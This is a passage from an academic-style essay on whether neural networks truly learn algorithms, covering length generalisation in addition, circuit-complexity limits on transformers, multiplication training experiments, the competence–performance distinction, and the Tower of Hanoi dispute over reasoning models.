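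Reversing the digits changes the task more deeply, because a network that starts with the units no longer has to look ahead for carries. It needs only the current column and the carry from the previous one. The digits in the previous column determine that carry unless they add up to 9. In that case, there is a carry if the network wrote 0 in that column and none if it wrote 9.

This method works for numbers of any length and never requires looking back more than one column. Reversing the digits therefore makes a simpler algorithm sufficient, without giving the network the algorithm for the usual order.

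Zhou, Bradley and colleagues tested networks on sums such as 381 + 619, in which a carry passes through every column. With index hints, networks generalised to longer random sums whether they wrote the answer in reverse or in the usual order. On 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries, most networks that wrote the answer in reverse were perfect once their training covered more than 40 digits, but networks that used the usual order didn't generalise at all. Because the hints had solved the problem of finding the digits, this failure showed that the usual-order networks had learned a rule that worked only for short carries.

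When the researchers then made carries of every length equally common in training, networks that wrote the answer in the usual order also generalised to the hardest sums. The labels and the order of the digits stayed the same, so these networks had learned a different rule for carries. In this case the sceptic is right that the earlier networks lacked the algorithm.

Zhou, Alon and colleagues combined index hints, reversed digits and a relative encoding with randomised positions. They trained ten networks on numbers of up to 40 digits. The best got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right, and the others varied widely. All ten had the same design, were trained on the same data in the same order, and made no errors at the trained lengths. They differed only in their random starting weights, yet they computed different functions of longer numbers.

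All these repairs involve training a new network. If the new network succeeds, its design and training data were enough for it to learn to add longer numbers. Its success doesn't prove that the old network already had the algorithm, because the old network had different weights.

### More recent ways to extend the range

In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained networks to add numbers of up to 16 digits, in reverse order, along with two related tasks on numbers of up to 32 digits. One task was to add each column without carrying, and the other was to mark where carries occur. The best networks could add numbers well beyond 16 digits, which networks trained only on addition could not. The results again varied with the random starting weights.

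Cai and colleagues also tried a task that used the same format but only required copying the first number. This didn't help, so seeing longer inputs wasn't enough. Column sums and carries are the two parts of addition, so training on them at the longer length taught the network most of the algorithm and left it to combine the parts. But copying one number doesn't involve matching its digits with another's, so this comparison can't rule out faulty alignment as the original problem. Training on longer subtraction problems, which do involve matching digits, also helped.

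In self-improvement training, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2025, a network answers problems slightly longer than its training examples and then trains on its own answers. This extends the range of lengths in its training data.

Other researchers have built more of the solution into the network. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes networks that repeat the same layers more times for longer problems. In *Rational Transductors* (2026), an added component can track whether there is a carry. Wei's network is a row of cells that all apply the same rule to themselves and their neighbours until they settle. After training on 16-digit numbers, it added million-digit numbers without a mistake. Because all the cells share the same weights, the network cannot learn a separate rule for each column, but it still learned the shared rule from training.

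In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) trained a small network on the individual steps of addition, using recordings of a program that adds numbers on a grid by reading and writing one square at a time. The recordings show each move and each symbol, but not the program's internal state. After training on only 225 sums of numbers with up to three digits, the network made no mistakes in their tests on numbers of up to 2,450 digits, the longest their hardware's memory allowed. They tested 110 sums at each length, which gives only a rough estimate of how often the network gets a whole sum wrong. But each sum at the longest length takes about 12 million steps, so the network completed more than a billion steps without an error.

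Success on long numbers can also be misleading. Papazov and colleagues describe an earlier network, the Neural GPU, whose best versions trained on binary numbers of up to 20 digits and then correctly added random 2,000-digit ones. In later tests, it failed on some numbers with only a few digits if those digits formed a regular pattern. Papazov and colleagues therefore included pairs such as 777 and 444 in their own tests. They note that no general procedure can determine whether any two programs of this kind behave identically. It is still possible to prove that a particular system always adds correctly, as Mohsenvand did for the worksheet system.

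### Telling the diagnoses apart inside a network

A researcher who wants to know why a particular network fails has to examine it without retraining it. Suppose it writes a wrong digit in the twelfth column of a long sum. The researcher can first check which digits the attention heads are drawing on, and then force the heads to use the digits from the correct column while leaving everything else unchanged. The three diagnoses predict different results:

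| Diagnosis | Digits the heads use before the change | Answer after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong function | The ones its rule requires | Still wrong, in the way the rule predicts |
| Right function on a bounded domain | Possibly the correct ones | Still wrong, with no consistent rule |
| Right procedure, faulty position information | Often neighbouring ones | Correct |

The researcher has to correct the choice of digits for a column and leave the network's information about the column as it is. Copying all the activations for the column from a short sum that the network gets right wouldn't be enough. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so copying everything would repeat the short calculation.

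Beckmann and colleagues did something similar with the taxi model, without retraining it. Strengthening the model's signal for the taxi's current position reduced its illegal turns, so faulty position information had probably caused many of them.

The evidence for addition is less direct. Jelassi and colleagues observed that some networks learn the digits together and others learn them separately, but this describes how training proceeds, and a network could learn several separate rules at the same time. They also tested a network with relative positions on 20-digit sums, and almost all its mistakes were on sums with at least three carries, including two in a row. In Zhou, Alon and colleagues' networks, mistakes were about equally common with and without carries, and most wrong answers had only one wrong digit. The first network may therefore have had a limited rule for carries, while the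 others seem mostly to have made scattered errors.

Finding information about digits inside a network isn't enough to show that it has a general procedure. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained transformers to halve even numbers and to triple odd numbers and add one. Probes could read the input's remainder after division by 8 just as accurately from a network with random weights as from a trained one. In the main experiments the numbers were in base 8, so this remainder was the last digit of the input. Probes for the first digit of the answer, which depends on several digits of the input, did distinguish the two networks.

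In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote small trained transformers as RASP programs and used interventions to find a small part of each program that was sufficient for the task. For networks that did generalise to longer inputs, this often produced a short program that people could understand. The original conjecture had left open whether such networks contain a general rule, and this result supports the idea that they do.

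### What failure on longer inputs refutes

Wrong answers to long sums refute the claim that a network adds numbers of every length, whatever causes the errors, but they don't refute the claim that it adds numbers of the lengths it was trained on. A pocket calculator also has a length limit, but a good one shows an error when a number is too long, while these networks return a wrong answer that looks like any other answer.

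Wei's stronger conclusion, that the network hasn't learned the rule at all, is a claim about mechanism, and a low score can't establish it. The conclusion would be true of a network that uses the hundreds digit as a carry signal, but false of one that adds every column correctly and sometimes picks out the wrong digits.

The carry signal also counts against the immunity thesis. A researcher could find this signal in a network trained only on two-digit sums, and find nothing else that sets the hundreds digit. Before testing the network on any three-digit sums, the researcher could then reject the claim that it adds numbers up to 999.

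## Functions a transformer cannot compute, and functions it can compute but does not learn

Theorists can reject some capability claims without tracing what a particular network does. They need to know only its number of layers and the precision of its arithmetic, because no choice of weights would make those claims true. For example, a transformer probably can't compose arbitrarily long lists of permutations in one forward pass. With the right weights, it can multiply four-digit numbers in one pass, but ordinary training doesn't produce those weights.

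### Composing permutations of five objects

Five cups stand in a row in the order ABCDE. One permutation swaps the first two cups, and another moves the first cup to the end. Swapping and then moving gives ACDEB, while moving and then swapping gives CBDEA. The task is to read a list of such permutations and report the final order of the cups. A network can't do this just by counting how often each permutation appears, because the result also depends on their order.

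Combining 1,024 permutations one at a time takes about a thousand steps. Combining neighbouring pairs in parallel leaves 512 permutations after one round, 256 after two, and one after 10. Doubling the list adds one round. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it could handle lists of every length only if some fixed number of rounds were always enough.

Complexity theorists study this question with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that work on bits. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Two classes of circuit matter here, and in both of them the number of gates can grow only as fast as some fixed power of the input length:

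- In NC<sup>1</sup>, each gate reads at most two bits, and the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. The team's method fits in this class.
- In TC<sup>0</sup>, the depth is fixed, but a gate can read any number of bits at once. Some gates check whether more than half of their inputs are 1, which lets the circuit count.

According to Tell (2025), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Lower Bounds*, researchers were already using TC<sup>0</sup> as a simplified model of shallow neural networks in the 1960s. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that TC<sup>0</sup> circuits can compute anything a transformer can compute in one forward pass, provided that the transformer's numbers have log precision. For an input of n tokens, each number then has at most about log n bits, which is enough to specify a position in the input.

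The proof relies mainly on each layer having a fixed depth. An attention head computes a weighted sum over the tokens, and a circuit that can count can add n such numbers at a fixed depth. The MLP handles each token separately, which also takes a fixed depth. Since the number of layers is fixed too, a longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper.

In 1989, David Barrington published a proof that any function in NC<sup>1</sup> can be turned into a list of permutations of five objects, each chosen according to one bit of the input, so that composing the list determines the function's value. If TC<sup>0</sup> circuits could compose every such list, they could compute everything in NC<sup>1</sup>. Since TC<sup>0</sup> is contained in NC<sup>1</sup>, the two classes would then be the same. TC<sup>0</sup> circuits can compose lists of permutations of four or fewer objects.

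### Which limits are proved

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem needs no unproved assumption, but the conclusion that a transformer can't compose permutations depends on one, which is that TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> are different.

A weaker kind of transformer has a limit that doesn't depend on this assumption. If the number of bits in each number doesn't grow with the input, one forward pass stays within AC<sup>0</sup>, a class like TC<sup>0</sup> but without the gates that count. *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* (Göller and Manuel, 2026) cites work from 1984 that separated AC<sup>0</sup> from NC<sup>1</sup>. AC<sup>0</sup> circuits can't compute parity for inputs of every length, and composing permutations includes parity as a special case. If every permutation in a list either swaps the first two cups or leaves the cups as they are, the cups end in their original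 order exactly when the number of swaps is even.

| Conclusion about one forward pass | Status |
|---|---|
| With a fixed number of bits per number, it can't compute parity at every length | Proved |
| With a fixed number of bits per number, it can't compose five-object permutations at every length | Proved |
| With log precision, it stays within TC<sup>0</sup> | Proved |
| With log precision, it can't compose five-object permutations at every length | Assumes TC<sup>0</sup> ≠ NC<sup>1</sup> |

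AI systems settled many questions in complexity theory in late 2026, but apparently not whether TC<sup>0</sup> equals NC<sup>1</sup>. In November, Göller and Manuel still described a separation of the two as a possible future result. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of AI-produced papers as of 7 October, doesn't list one. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP later in November. This is a major result about circuits that add and multiply numbers, but it doesn't settle the TC<sup>0</sup> question.

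Most complexity theorists expect TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> to be different, but expectations of this kind have recently become less reliable. Researchers had derived many results from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999 and implies that a certain logic problem takes exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI disproved the hypothesis. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) point out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the results derived from it could still be true. Similarly, if TC<sup>0</sup> turned out to equal NC<sup>1</sup>, the argument against transformers would fail, but this would not show that a transformer can compose permutations.

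Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved a weaker result without the assumption in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*. It applies to networks in which each token can use only earlier tokens, as in most language models. For such a network with L layers to follow a chain of L functions given in its input, its vectors must get longer as a fixed power of the input length. This limits how efficiently a network can do the task, but doesn't show that the task is impossible for every network with L layers.

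All these results depend on details of the architecture. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists numerical precision, the type of attention, the position encoding and the use of a chain of thought among the choices that can change what a transformer can compute. A limit proved for one kind of network may not apply to a model that mixes attention with other components.

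### Short lists and deeper networks

None of these theorems rules out a network that composes lists of permutations up to a fixed length, such as 20. There are only finitely many such lists, so a large enough circuit could store all the answers.

Experiments give a better idea of where particular networks fail. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers to compose permutations from a set called A<sub>5</sub>. It contains the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, so random guessing is right one time in 60. They trained the networks to give the running result after every permutation. In one forward pass, the networks could keep track of about this many permutations:

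| Layers | Permutations tracked |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 30 |
| 8 | 110 |

The two-layer network's limit stayed at about 8 however long the list was. The result fits the theory but doesn't test whether TC<sup>0</sup> equals NC<sup>1</sup>, because a trained network can fail at 31 permutations even if better weights would let the same network handle 200.

He and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, describing the permutations in words as rotations of an object. With its full chain of thought, the largest model got 62% of lists of four rotations right. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler text, no model got more than 3% right at any length. This is weak evidence for the theoretical limit, because the models did just as badly without a chain on two easier sets of operations, which TC<sup>0</sup> circuits can handle at every length. The limit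 also applies to very long lists, so it can't explain failure on a list of four. The models had probably just not learned to solve this kind of problem without writing out the steps.

### Padding, looping and chain of thought

Researchers can give a transformer more computation in several ways, and only some of them get around the limit.

**Padding** means adding blank tokens to the input. The network can use the extra positions as working space, but it still has the same number of layers. He and colleagues describe filler tokens as adding width and not depth. With enough padding, a transformer with log precision can compute exactly the functions in TC<sup>0</sup>. Padding therefore doesn't let it compose long lists of permutations if TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> are different.

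**Looping** means running the same layers repeatedly before giving an answer. A fixed number of repetitions leaves the network within TC<sup>0</sup>. If the number of repetitions can grow with the logarithm of the input length, the network can combine permutations in pairs. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that this much depth is also enough to tell whether two points in a graph are connected. With more repetitions, the network can compute still more functions.

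A chain of thought adds a forward pass for every token the model writes. To compose permutations, the model can write the order of the cups after each permutation. It then only needs to apply one permutation at a time to the latest order, which a shallow network can easily do.

In experiments by He and colleagues, small networks had perfect accuracy on lists of up to 128 permutations when they wrote out every intermediate result. When the researchers replaced these results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing. The networks' success therefore depended on the content of what they wrote, not just on having more tokens.

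The researchers also trained networks to write only every kth result, such as every second or fourth. None did better than guessing. The theory doesn't predict this failure, since a network that writes every second result has to combine only two new permutations at a time, and four-layer networks trained differently could track about 30 in one pass. The failure more likely came from what the networks had learned than from a limit on what they could compute.

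If TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> are different, the claim "this model composes lists of any length" is false of a single forward pass, whatever the weights. It may be true if the model uses a chain of thought that can grow with the list. Real models can process only a limited amount of text, so any claim about lists of every length is an idealisation.

Under that idealisation, the theorems directly refute the immunity thesis. They rely on the number of layers and the precision of the arithmetic, which are facts about how a system works, and the conclusion follows without running any lists through the network. A defender can again limit the claim to short lists, but the facts about mechanism will then have determined which version of the claim is still worth defending.

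### Shortcuts through an automaton

A shallow network may still be able to do some tasks that people would do one step at a time, despite the limit on its number of steps. An automaton is a machine with a finite number of states that reads one symbol at a time and uses a fixed table to choose its next state. An automaton for parity has two states, "even" and "odd", and changes state whenever it reads a 1. The row of cups is also an automaton, with one state for each of the 120 possible orders.

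*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that a transformer can always give the same answers as an automaton while using far fewer layers than the automaton takes steps. For inputs of up to T symbols, it is enough for the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of T. The transformer can treat each symbol as a function from states to states and combine the functions in pairs, just as the team combines permutations.

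Many automata have an even shorter shortcut, in which the number of layers doesn't depend on T. For parity, a network can count all the 1s at once and check whether the total is even. It doesn't have to represent whether the first ten symbols contained an even number of 1s. The cups have no such shortcut unless TC<sup>0</sup> equals NC<sup>1</sup>. Göller and Manuel note that if the two classes are different, some task that an automaton can do is in NC<sup>1</sup> but not in TC<sup>0</sup>.

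Liu and colleagues also trained transformers on a range of automata and found that ordinary training often produced shortcuts. If a researcher looked inside such a network and didn't find the automaton's sequence of states, that wouldn't refute the claim that the network computes parity for strings of up to T symbols, because it might be counting instead of tracking states.

The automaton's table works for strings of every length, whereas a shortcut may work only up to a certain length. A network that combines neighbours in pairs for seven rounds can handle 128 symbols, but 129 symbols need an eighth round. The shortcuts that Liu and colleagues' networks learned also tended to fail on inputs unlike those in training. Finding a shortcut therefore gives a researcher good reason to ask where its range ends, but no reason to doubt correct answers within that range.

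### Functions that no bounded mind could compute

Cognitive scientists used limits on computation to reject claims at Marr's computational level long before anyone applied those limits to transformers. In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), Iris van Rooij argues that people can have a cognitive capacity only if the function it computes is tractable, which roughly means that a mind with limited time and memory could compute it. A proposal that people compute some function is therefore wrong if computing that function would take longer than a human lifetime, even if the proposal fits every experiment so far.

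Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, use the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, a problem that seems intractable. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. This is one of thousands of problems linked so that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP problem, which was still open in December 2026. A psychologist who rejects a theory because it requires solving one of these problems is therefore assuming, as most computer scientists do, that no fast method exists.

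Many researchers define a tractable function as one that can be computed in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Van Rooij thinks this definition could exclude true theories, because some functions are slow to compute only for unusual inputs.

For example, suppose a host wants to leave as few people as possible out of a party so that no two guests dislike each other. With 100 people, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible guest lists. But the host can pick any two people who dislike each other, try leaving out each in turn, and repeat this with the people who remain. If leaving out 10 people is enough, this takes at most 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, sequences of choices. The problem becomes hard only when many people must be left out.

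Van Rooij therefore proposes that a theory is acceptable if the difficulty comes entirely from some quantity k that is small in the situations people face. In symbols, the time needed should be at most

f(k) · n<sup>c</sup>

where n is the size of the input, c is a constant, and f can grow as fast as it likes. In the party example, f(k) is 2<sup>k</sup>. This is a principled way to restrict a domain, since the restriction comes from the structure of the problem and not from a list of the cases people get right. But the psychologist then needs evidence that k really is small in everyday life.

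Another possible defence is that people use heuristics to compute an intractable function. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) reject this in *Intractability and the Use of Heuristics in Psychological Explanations* because a heuristic that gives a different answer for some inputs computes a different function. They recommend changing the computational-level theory to match that function. This objection is weaker against a capability claim that permits some error rate, but keeping the error small may be no easier than computing the function exactly. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a proof that in problems like the party example, even guaranteeing to leave out fewer than, say, 1.9 times as many people as necessary is as hard as the thousands of equivalent problems.

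Van Rooij uses facts about the mind's resources to draw a conclusion about which function it computes. Premise 3 of the immunity argument rules out such an inference. The corresponding argument about transformers is more precise in one respect, because we can count a transformer's layers but don't know exactly how many steps a brain can take.

### Multiplication

None of the limits on transformers rules out multiplication. TC<sup>0</sup> circuits can multiply numbers of any length, because they can compute all the products of pairs of digits at once and then add them up at a fixed depth. Yet in 2022 Fortnow gave multiplying large numbers as an example of simple arithmetic that machine learning seemed unable to learn (quoted in Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026, *Another Step Towards Optiland*).

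The best-known early evidence of failure comes from *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. Dziri and colleagues argued that transformers match parts of a calculation to parts they have seen in training instead of learning a general procedure. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can learn it as a simple pattern and still get the middle digits wrong.

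This score is now out of date, since GPT-6.1 Sol got every product in Mohsenvand's test right. But that model could write out its working first, so the result doesn't show what it could do in one forward pass.

#### What the middle digits require

To multiply 47 by 36, a person can work from right to left and keep a running sum for each column:

1. Units: 7 × 6 = 42. Write 2 and carry 4.
2. Tens: (4 × 6) + (7 × 3) + 4 = 49. Write 9 and carry 4.
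3. Hundreds: (4 × 3) + 4 = 16. Write 16 to complete the answer, 1692.

In general, if a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>j</sub> are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0, the running sum for column k is

s<sub>k</sub> = Σ<sub>i+j=k</sub> a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>j</sub> + ⌊s<sub>k−1</sub> / 10⌋

and the digit to write is the last digit of s<sub>k</sub>. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. When both numbers have four digits, the thousands column combines four products and a carry that depends on six more. The units column needs only one product.

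#### The same network with and without help

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained two-layer transformers to multiply four-digit numbers without writing intermediate steps. With ordinary training, fewer than 1% of the answers were right. A 12-layer network did no better.

The researchers then trained a two-layer network with a method called implicit chain of thought. The training examples at first included written steps, which the researchers gradually removed until the network had to answer immediately. The trained network got every test problem right. They found that its attention heads compute products of pairs of digits, store them at earlier positions, and retrieve the ones needed for each digit of the answer. Probes could also read the running sums from its activations.

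This suggested a simpler form of help. They trained another two-layer network on the answers alone, but added an auxiliary loss that penalized the network according to how badly a simple probe predicted the running sum s<sub>k</sub> from its activations. The network got 99% of the problems right. The penalty applied only during training, so the finished network multiplied without outside help.

The experiment separates two claims. "A two-layer transformer can multiply four-digit numbers" means that some choice of weights would do it, so one successful network proves it, however often ordinary training fails. "This network can multiply four-digit numbers" is about particular weights, and it is false of the network trained in the ordinary way, even though the other network succeeds.

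Experiments by He and colleagues showed a similar gap for a set of 60 operations that combines permutations of four objects with positions on a five-hour clock. A circuit of fixed depth can compose any list of these operations, but without a chain of thought the networks got only a quarter of long lists right. They had learned the part of the result that doesn't depend on the order of the list, which narrows the answer to four possibilities, and guessed among those. The researchers attribute the failure to training. The multiplication experiment is clearer evidence of a training failure, because it produced weights that solve the task in a network of the same size. For the list task, the theory of circuits guarantees only that some fixed depth is enough, which might be more than the four layers the researchers used.

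#### Whether distance is the problem

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary training to long-range dependencies. In their view, the middle digits of the answer require information from many distant digits, and training settles on weights that use only some of it. They have good evidence that the failed network lacks this information, because the digits of its answers didn't depend on all the digits they should have.

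It is less clear that distance made the information hard to learn. The distance between two digits depends on how the problem is written. If a network received the products a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>j</sub> in a grid, the ones that belong to the same column of the answer would lie along a diagonal. The network could then multiply by adding them up and passing on the carries, moving only between neighbouring squares. An attention head can also connect distant tokens as directly as neighbouring ones, so distance alone needn't make a calculation harder for a transformer.

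The auxiliary loss doesn't settle the question either. It gave the network a target for an intermediate result without bringing any digits closer together, and such a target would also help if the real difficulty were combining ten products when the only feedback is whether the final digit is right. A better test would keep the number of products the same and change only the distance between the digits, for example by adding blank tokens between them. If distance is the cause, learning should get harder as the distance grows.

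The failed network's answers already show that it can't multiply, whichever explanation is right. The explanation matters for deciding what to change to train a network that can. The one based on distance is a reason to change the layout of the problem or the network's access to distant digits, while the other is a reason to give the network feedback on intermediate results.

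## When a failure is blamed on something other than the algorithm

A person who knows how to add may still get a sum wrong after misreading a 7 as a 1. Similarly, someone who believes that an AI system has a capability can argue that its algorithm is sound and that its wrong answers come from something else, such as a limit on how much it can write, a confusing prompt, or an earlier mistake that it carried forward.

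Anyone who uses this defence claims that a system has the right algorithm even though its outputs are wrong. That is a claim about mechanism, so findings about mechanism can support or refute it, which makes the defence incompatible with the immunity thesis. The defence also needs limits, because anyone who could blame every wrong answer on interference would never have to give up a capability claim.

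### Competence and performance

Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim". English speakers also lose track of sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, probably because their working memory is limited. English speakers who can't understand Mandarin, however, lack knowledge of the language.

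Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare humans with machines have neglected this distinction. For example, a vision network that must choose from a fixed list of labels can't answer that an image shows nothing, so it may call a patch of noise an armadillo. Firestone recommends putting human limits on the machine, putting the machine's limits on people, or giving each a version of the task that suits it.

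Two of Firestone's examples from psychology show how to test the defence. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore showed them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated. The babies stared longer at the floating ones, which suggests that they did expect unsupported objects to fall. Chimpanzees may be unable to speak only because of the shape of their vocal tract, so researchers taught American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee raised among people. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

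In both cases, researchers removed the suspected obstacle and looked at what happened. The obstacle was a good explanation of the babies' behaviour and a bad explanation of Nim's. This suggests three conditions for blaming a failure on something other than the algorithm:

1. There is evidence for the interfering factor apart from the wrong answers themselves.
2. Removing the factor restores success.
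3. The change that removes it does not supply the algorithm.

The third condition matters because some changes would make almost any system succeed. Whispering the answers to a nervous pupil would help them pass a test, but it would also help a pupil who knew nothing. Even a change that gives too much help can be informative if the system still fails, as Nim did after years of teaching.

The conditions also make the defence precise. Let S be the system that gave the wrong answers and S* the same system without the interfering factor. The claim that S has the competence to compute a function is then an ordinary capability claim about S*. The original claim about S is still false if S makes too many mistakes. The defence replaces it with a claim about S*, a different system that may not exist.

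### Franks's objection

Nobody can give a person unlimited memory and find out which sentences they would then understand. Franks (1995), in *On Explanation in the Cognitive Sciences*, argues that idealisations of this kind prevent a theory of competence from working within Marr's three levels. Defagó and Sotelo (2001), in *El poder explicativo de las Teorías de Competencia*, reconstruct the argument, which applies to mental arithmetic as follows:

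1. An explanation at three levels works only if the algorithm computes the function at the top level and the hardware runs that algorithm.
2. A theory of competence says that a person can add numbers of any length. No real person could do this in their head, so the theory's function extends beyond the one the person computes.
3. If the theorist idealises the algorithm and the brain as well, the three levels match, but they describe an imaginary person.
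4. If the theorist describes the real algorithm and the real brain, they compute a different function from the one at the top, and the explanation breaks down.

Defagó and Sotelo reply that the two functions can differ without conflicting, because the function a person computes may be included in the one the competence theory specifies. They use "included" informally, but if a function is defined as a set of argument-value pairs, one function is included in another exactly when every pair in the first is also in the second. A person who adds three-digit numbers and gives up on longer ones computes a function included in addition, but a machine that computes quus does not, because it pairs 68 and 57 with 5. The reply therefore works for systems that give no answer beyond their limits, but not for the many networks that return wrong sums for numbers longer than those they were trained on.

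*Marr's Three Levels* sets a similar limit. A device that overflows only above some enormous number can reasonably count as an adder, but one that overflows above 7 can't. The idealisation has to be close to the system's real behaviour in normal working conditions, and there may be no general rule for how close.

Sarah Patterson replied to Franks in 1998. According to Franks's summary in *Idealizations, competence and explanation* (1999), Patterson held that competence and performance are separate systems and that neither involves idealisation, so it is a mistake to expect one three-level explanation to cover both. Franks responds that Patterson confuses dividing up explanations with dividing up systems, and that even if the two systems are distinct, an explanation of what someone actually says has to combine them, which brings back the questions about idealisation.

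Researchers can investigate whether Patterson's picture fits a neural network. It fits Millière and Rathkopf's example of a network whose general circuit for modular addition works while leftover memorised answers interfere with it. A researcher who removes the memorised answers has built S* and can test it. The picture doesn't fit a network in which the same weights produce both right and wrong answers, because that network has no separate competent part to isolate.

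Another way to avoid Franks's dilemma is to deny that a theory of competence belongs at Marr's top level. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* says a competence model specifies more than a function but less than an algorithm. It picks out a class of algorithms that share something important. Defagó and Sotelo also think Chomsky's theory is closer to an abstract description of an algorithm than to a description of a task. If a competence theory does specify a class of algorithms, finding that a system's algorithm falls outside that class would directly refute the claim that the system has the competence.

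### The Tower of Hanoi

A 2025 dispute about the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle, shows how hard it can be to decide what caused a failure. The puzzle has three pegs, with a stack of discs of different sizes on the first. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. A simple recursive procedure works for any number of discs. The player moves all but the largest disc to the spare peg, moves the largest to the third peg, then moves the others on top of it.

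Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models (language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering), including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models had to list every move needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and a simulator checked the lists. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the puzzle with five discs. The models began to fail at seven or eight discs, and with more discs their accuracy dropped to about zero. Near the point where accuracy collapsed, they also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones.

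Shojaee and colleagues then put the recursive procedure in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Accuracy didn't improve, and it still collapsed at about the same number of discs. They concluded that the models were limited in carrying out exact computations, not just in finding solutions.

#### Output limits

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) attributes the failures to the experiment. Listing each move takes about 10 tokens, and some models could write at most 64,000 tokens. A 12-disc solution needs about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disc solution about 82,000, so those models could not have written out the longest solutions, whatever their ability. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

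This explanation meets the first condition, because the output limits are known independently of the failures. But it doesn't fit the failures with eight discs, where the full list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short anyway. Shojaee and colleagues reply in a revised version of their paper that the first illegal or incorrect move usually came early, after about 40 of the 255 moves. If a model had only stopped too soon, the moves it did list would have been correct.

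In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the second condition by removing the need for long answers. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time and started each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight discs or more. This is strong evidence that the output limit was not the main cause, because each request also told the model where the discs were, which it would otherwise have had to work out. When two copies of the model took turns instead, they did worse, struggling with as few as four discs and often moving the same discs back and forth.

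#### Small slips on a long list

The failures might instead come from a small risk of error on every move. A model with a 1% risk per move would complete 31 moves 73% of the time but 255 moves only 8% of the time. Early mistakes are consistent with this explanation, because the model can make an error on any move, however long the list is.

The scores are an objection, though, because they imply that the risk of an error on each move depends on the size of the puzzle. Suppose Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc puzzle 96% of the time. If the risk were the same for every move in every puzzle, it would be about one in 760, and the model would solve the eight-disc puzzle 71% of the time. Its actual accuracy on that puzzle was close to zero. The same model sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs but failed before the 50th move with 12.

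Shojaee and colleagues also ruled out unlucky token sampling as the main cause. They made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token, and it still failed with eight discs. With the usual random sampling, it solved 18% of the eight-disc puzzles.

#### What supplying the algorithm showed

Giving the models the procedure deliberately breaks the third condition, so we would have learned little about what they already knew if they had succeeded. But they still failed, so ignorance of the procedure probably wasn't the main problem. This partly supports the defenders, since it suggests that the models had a suitable plan and couldn't carry it out.

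A weakness of the experiment is that following a recursive procedure requires a model to keep track of many unfinished steps, each waiting for a smaller version of the puzzle to be solved. An equivalent procedure needs no such record. The player alternates between moving the smallest disc to the next peg in a fixed cycle and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc. If models succeeded with this procedure, the difficulty would probably be keeping track of the recursion rather than making individual moves.

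Shojaee and colleagues ran the same test on a second puzzle that involves swapping red and blue checkers, and supplying an algorithm again didn't help. That result is weaker than it sounds because the algorithm tries possible moves and backtracks when it gets stuck, so a model that followed it would still have to do much of the searching.

#### An impossible puzzle and an easy one

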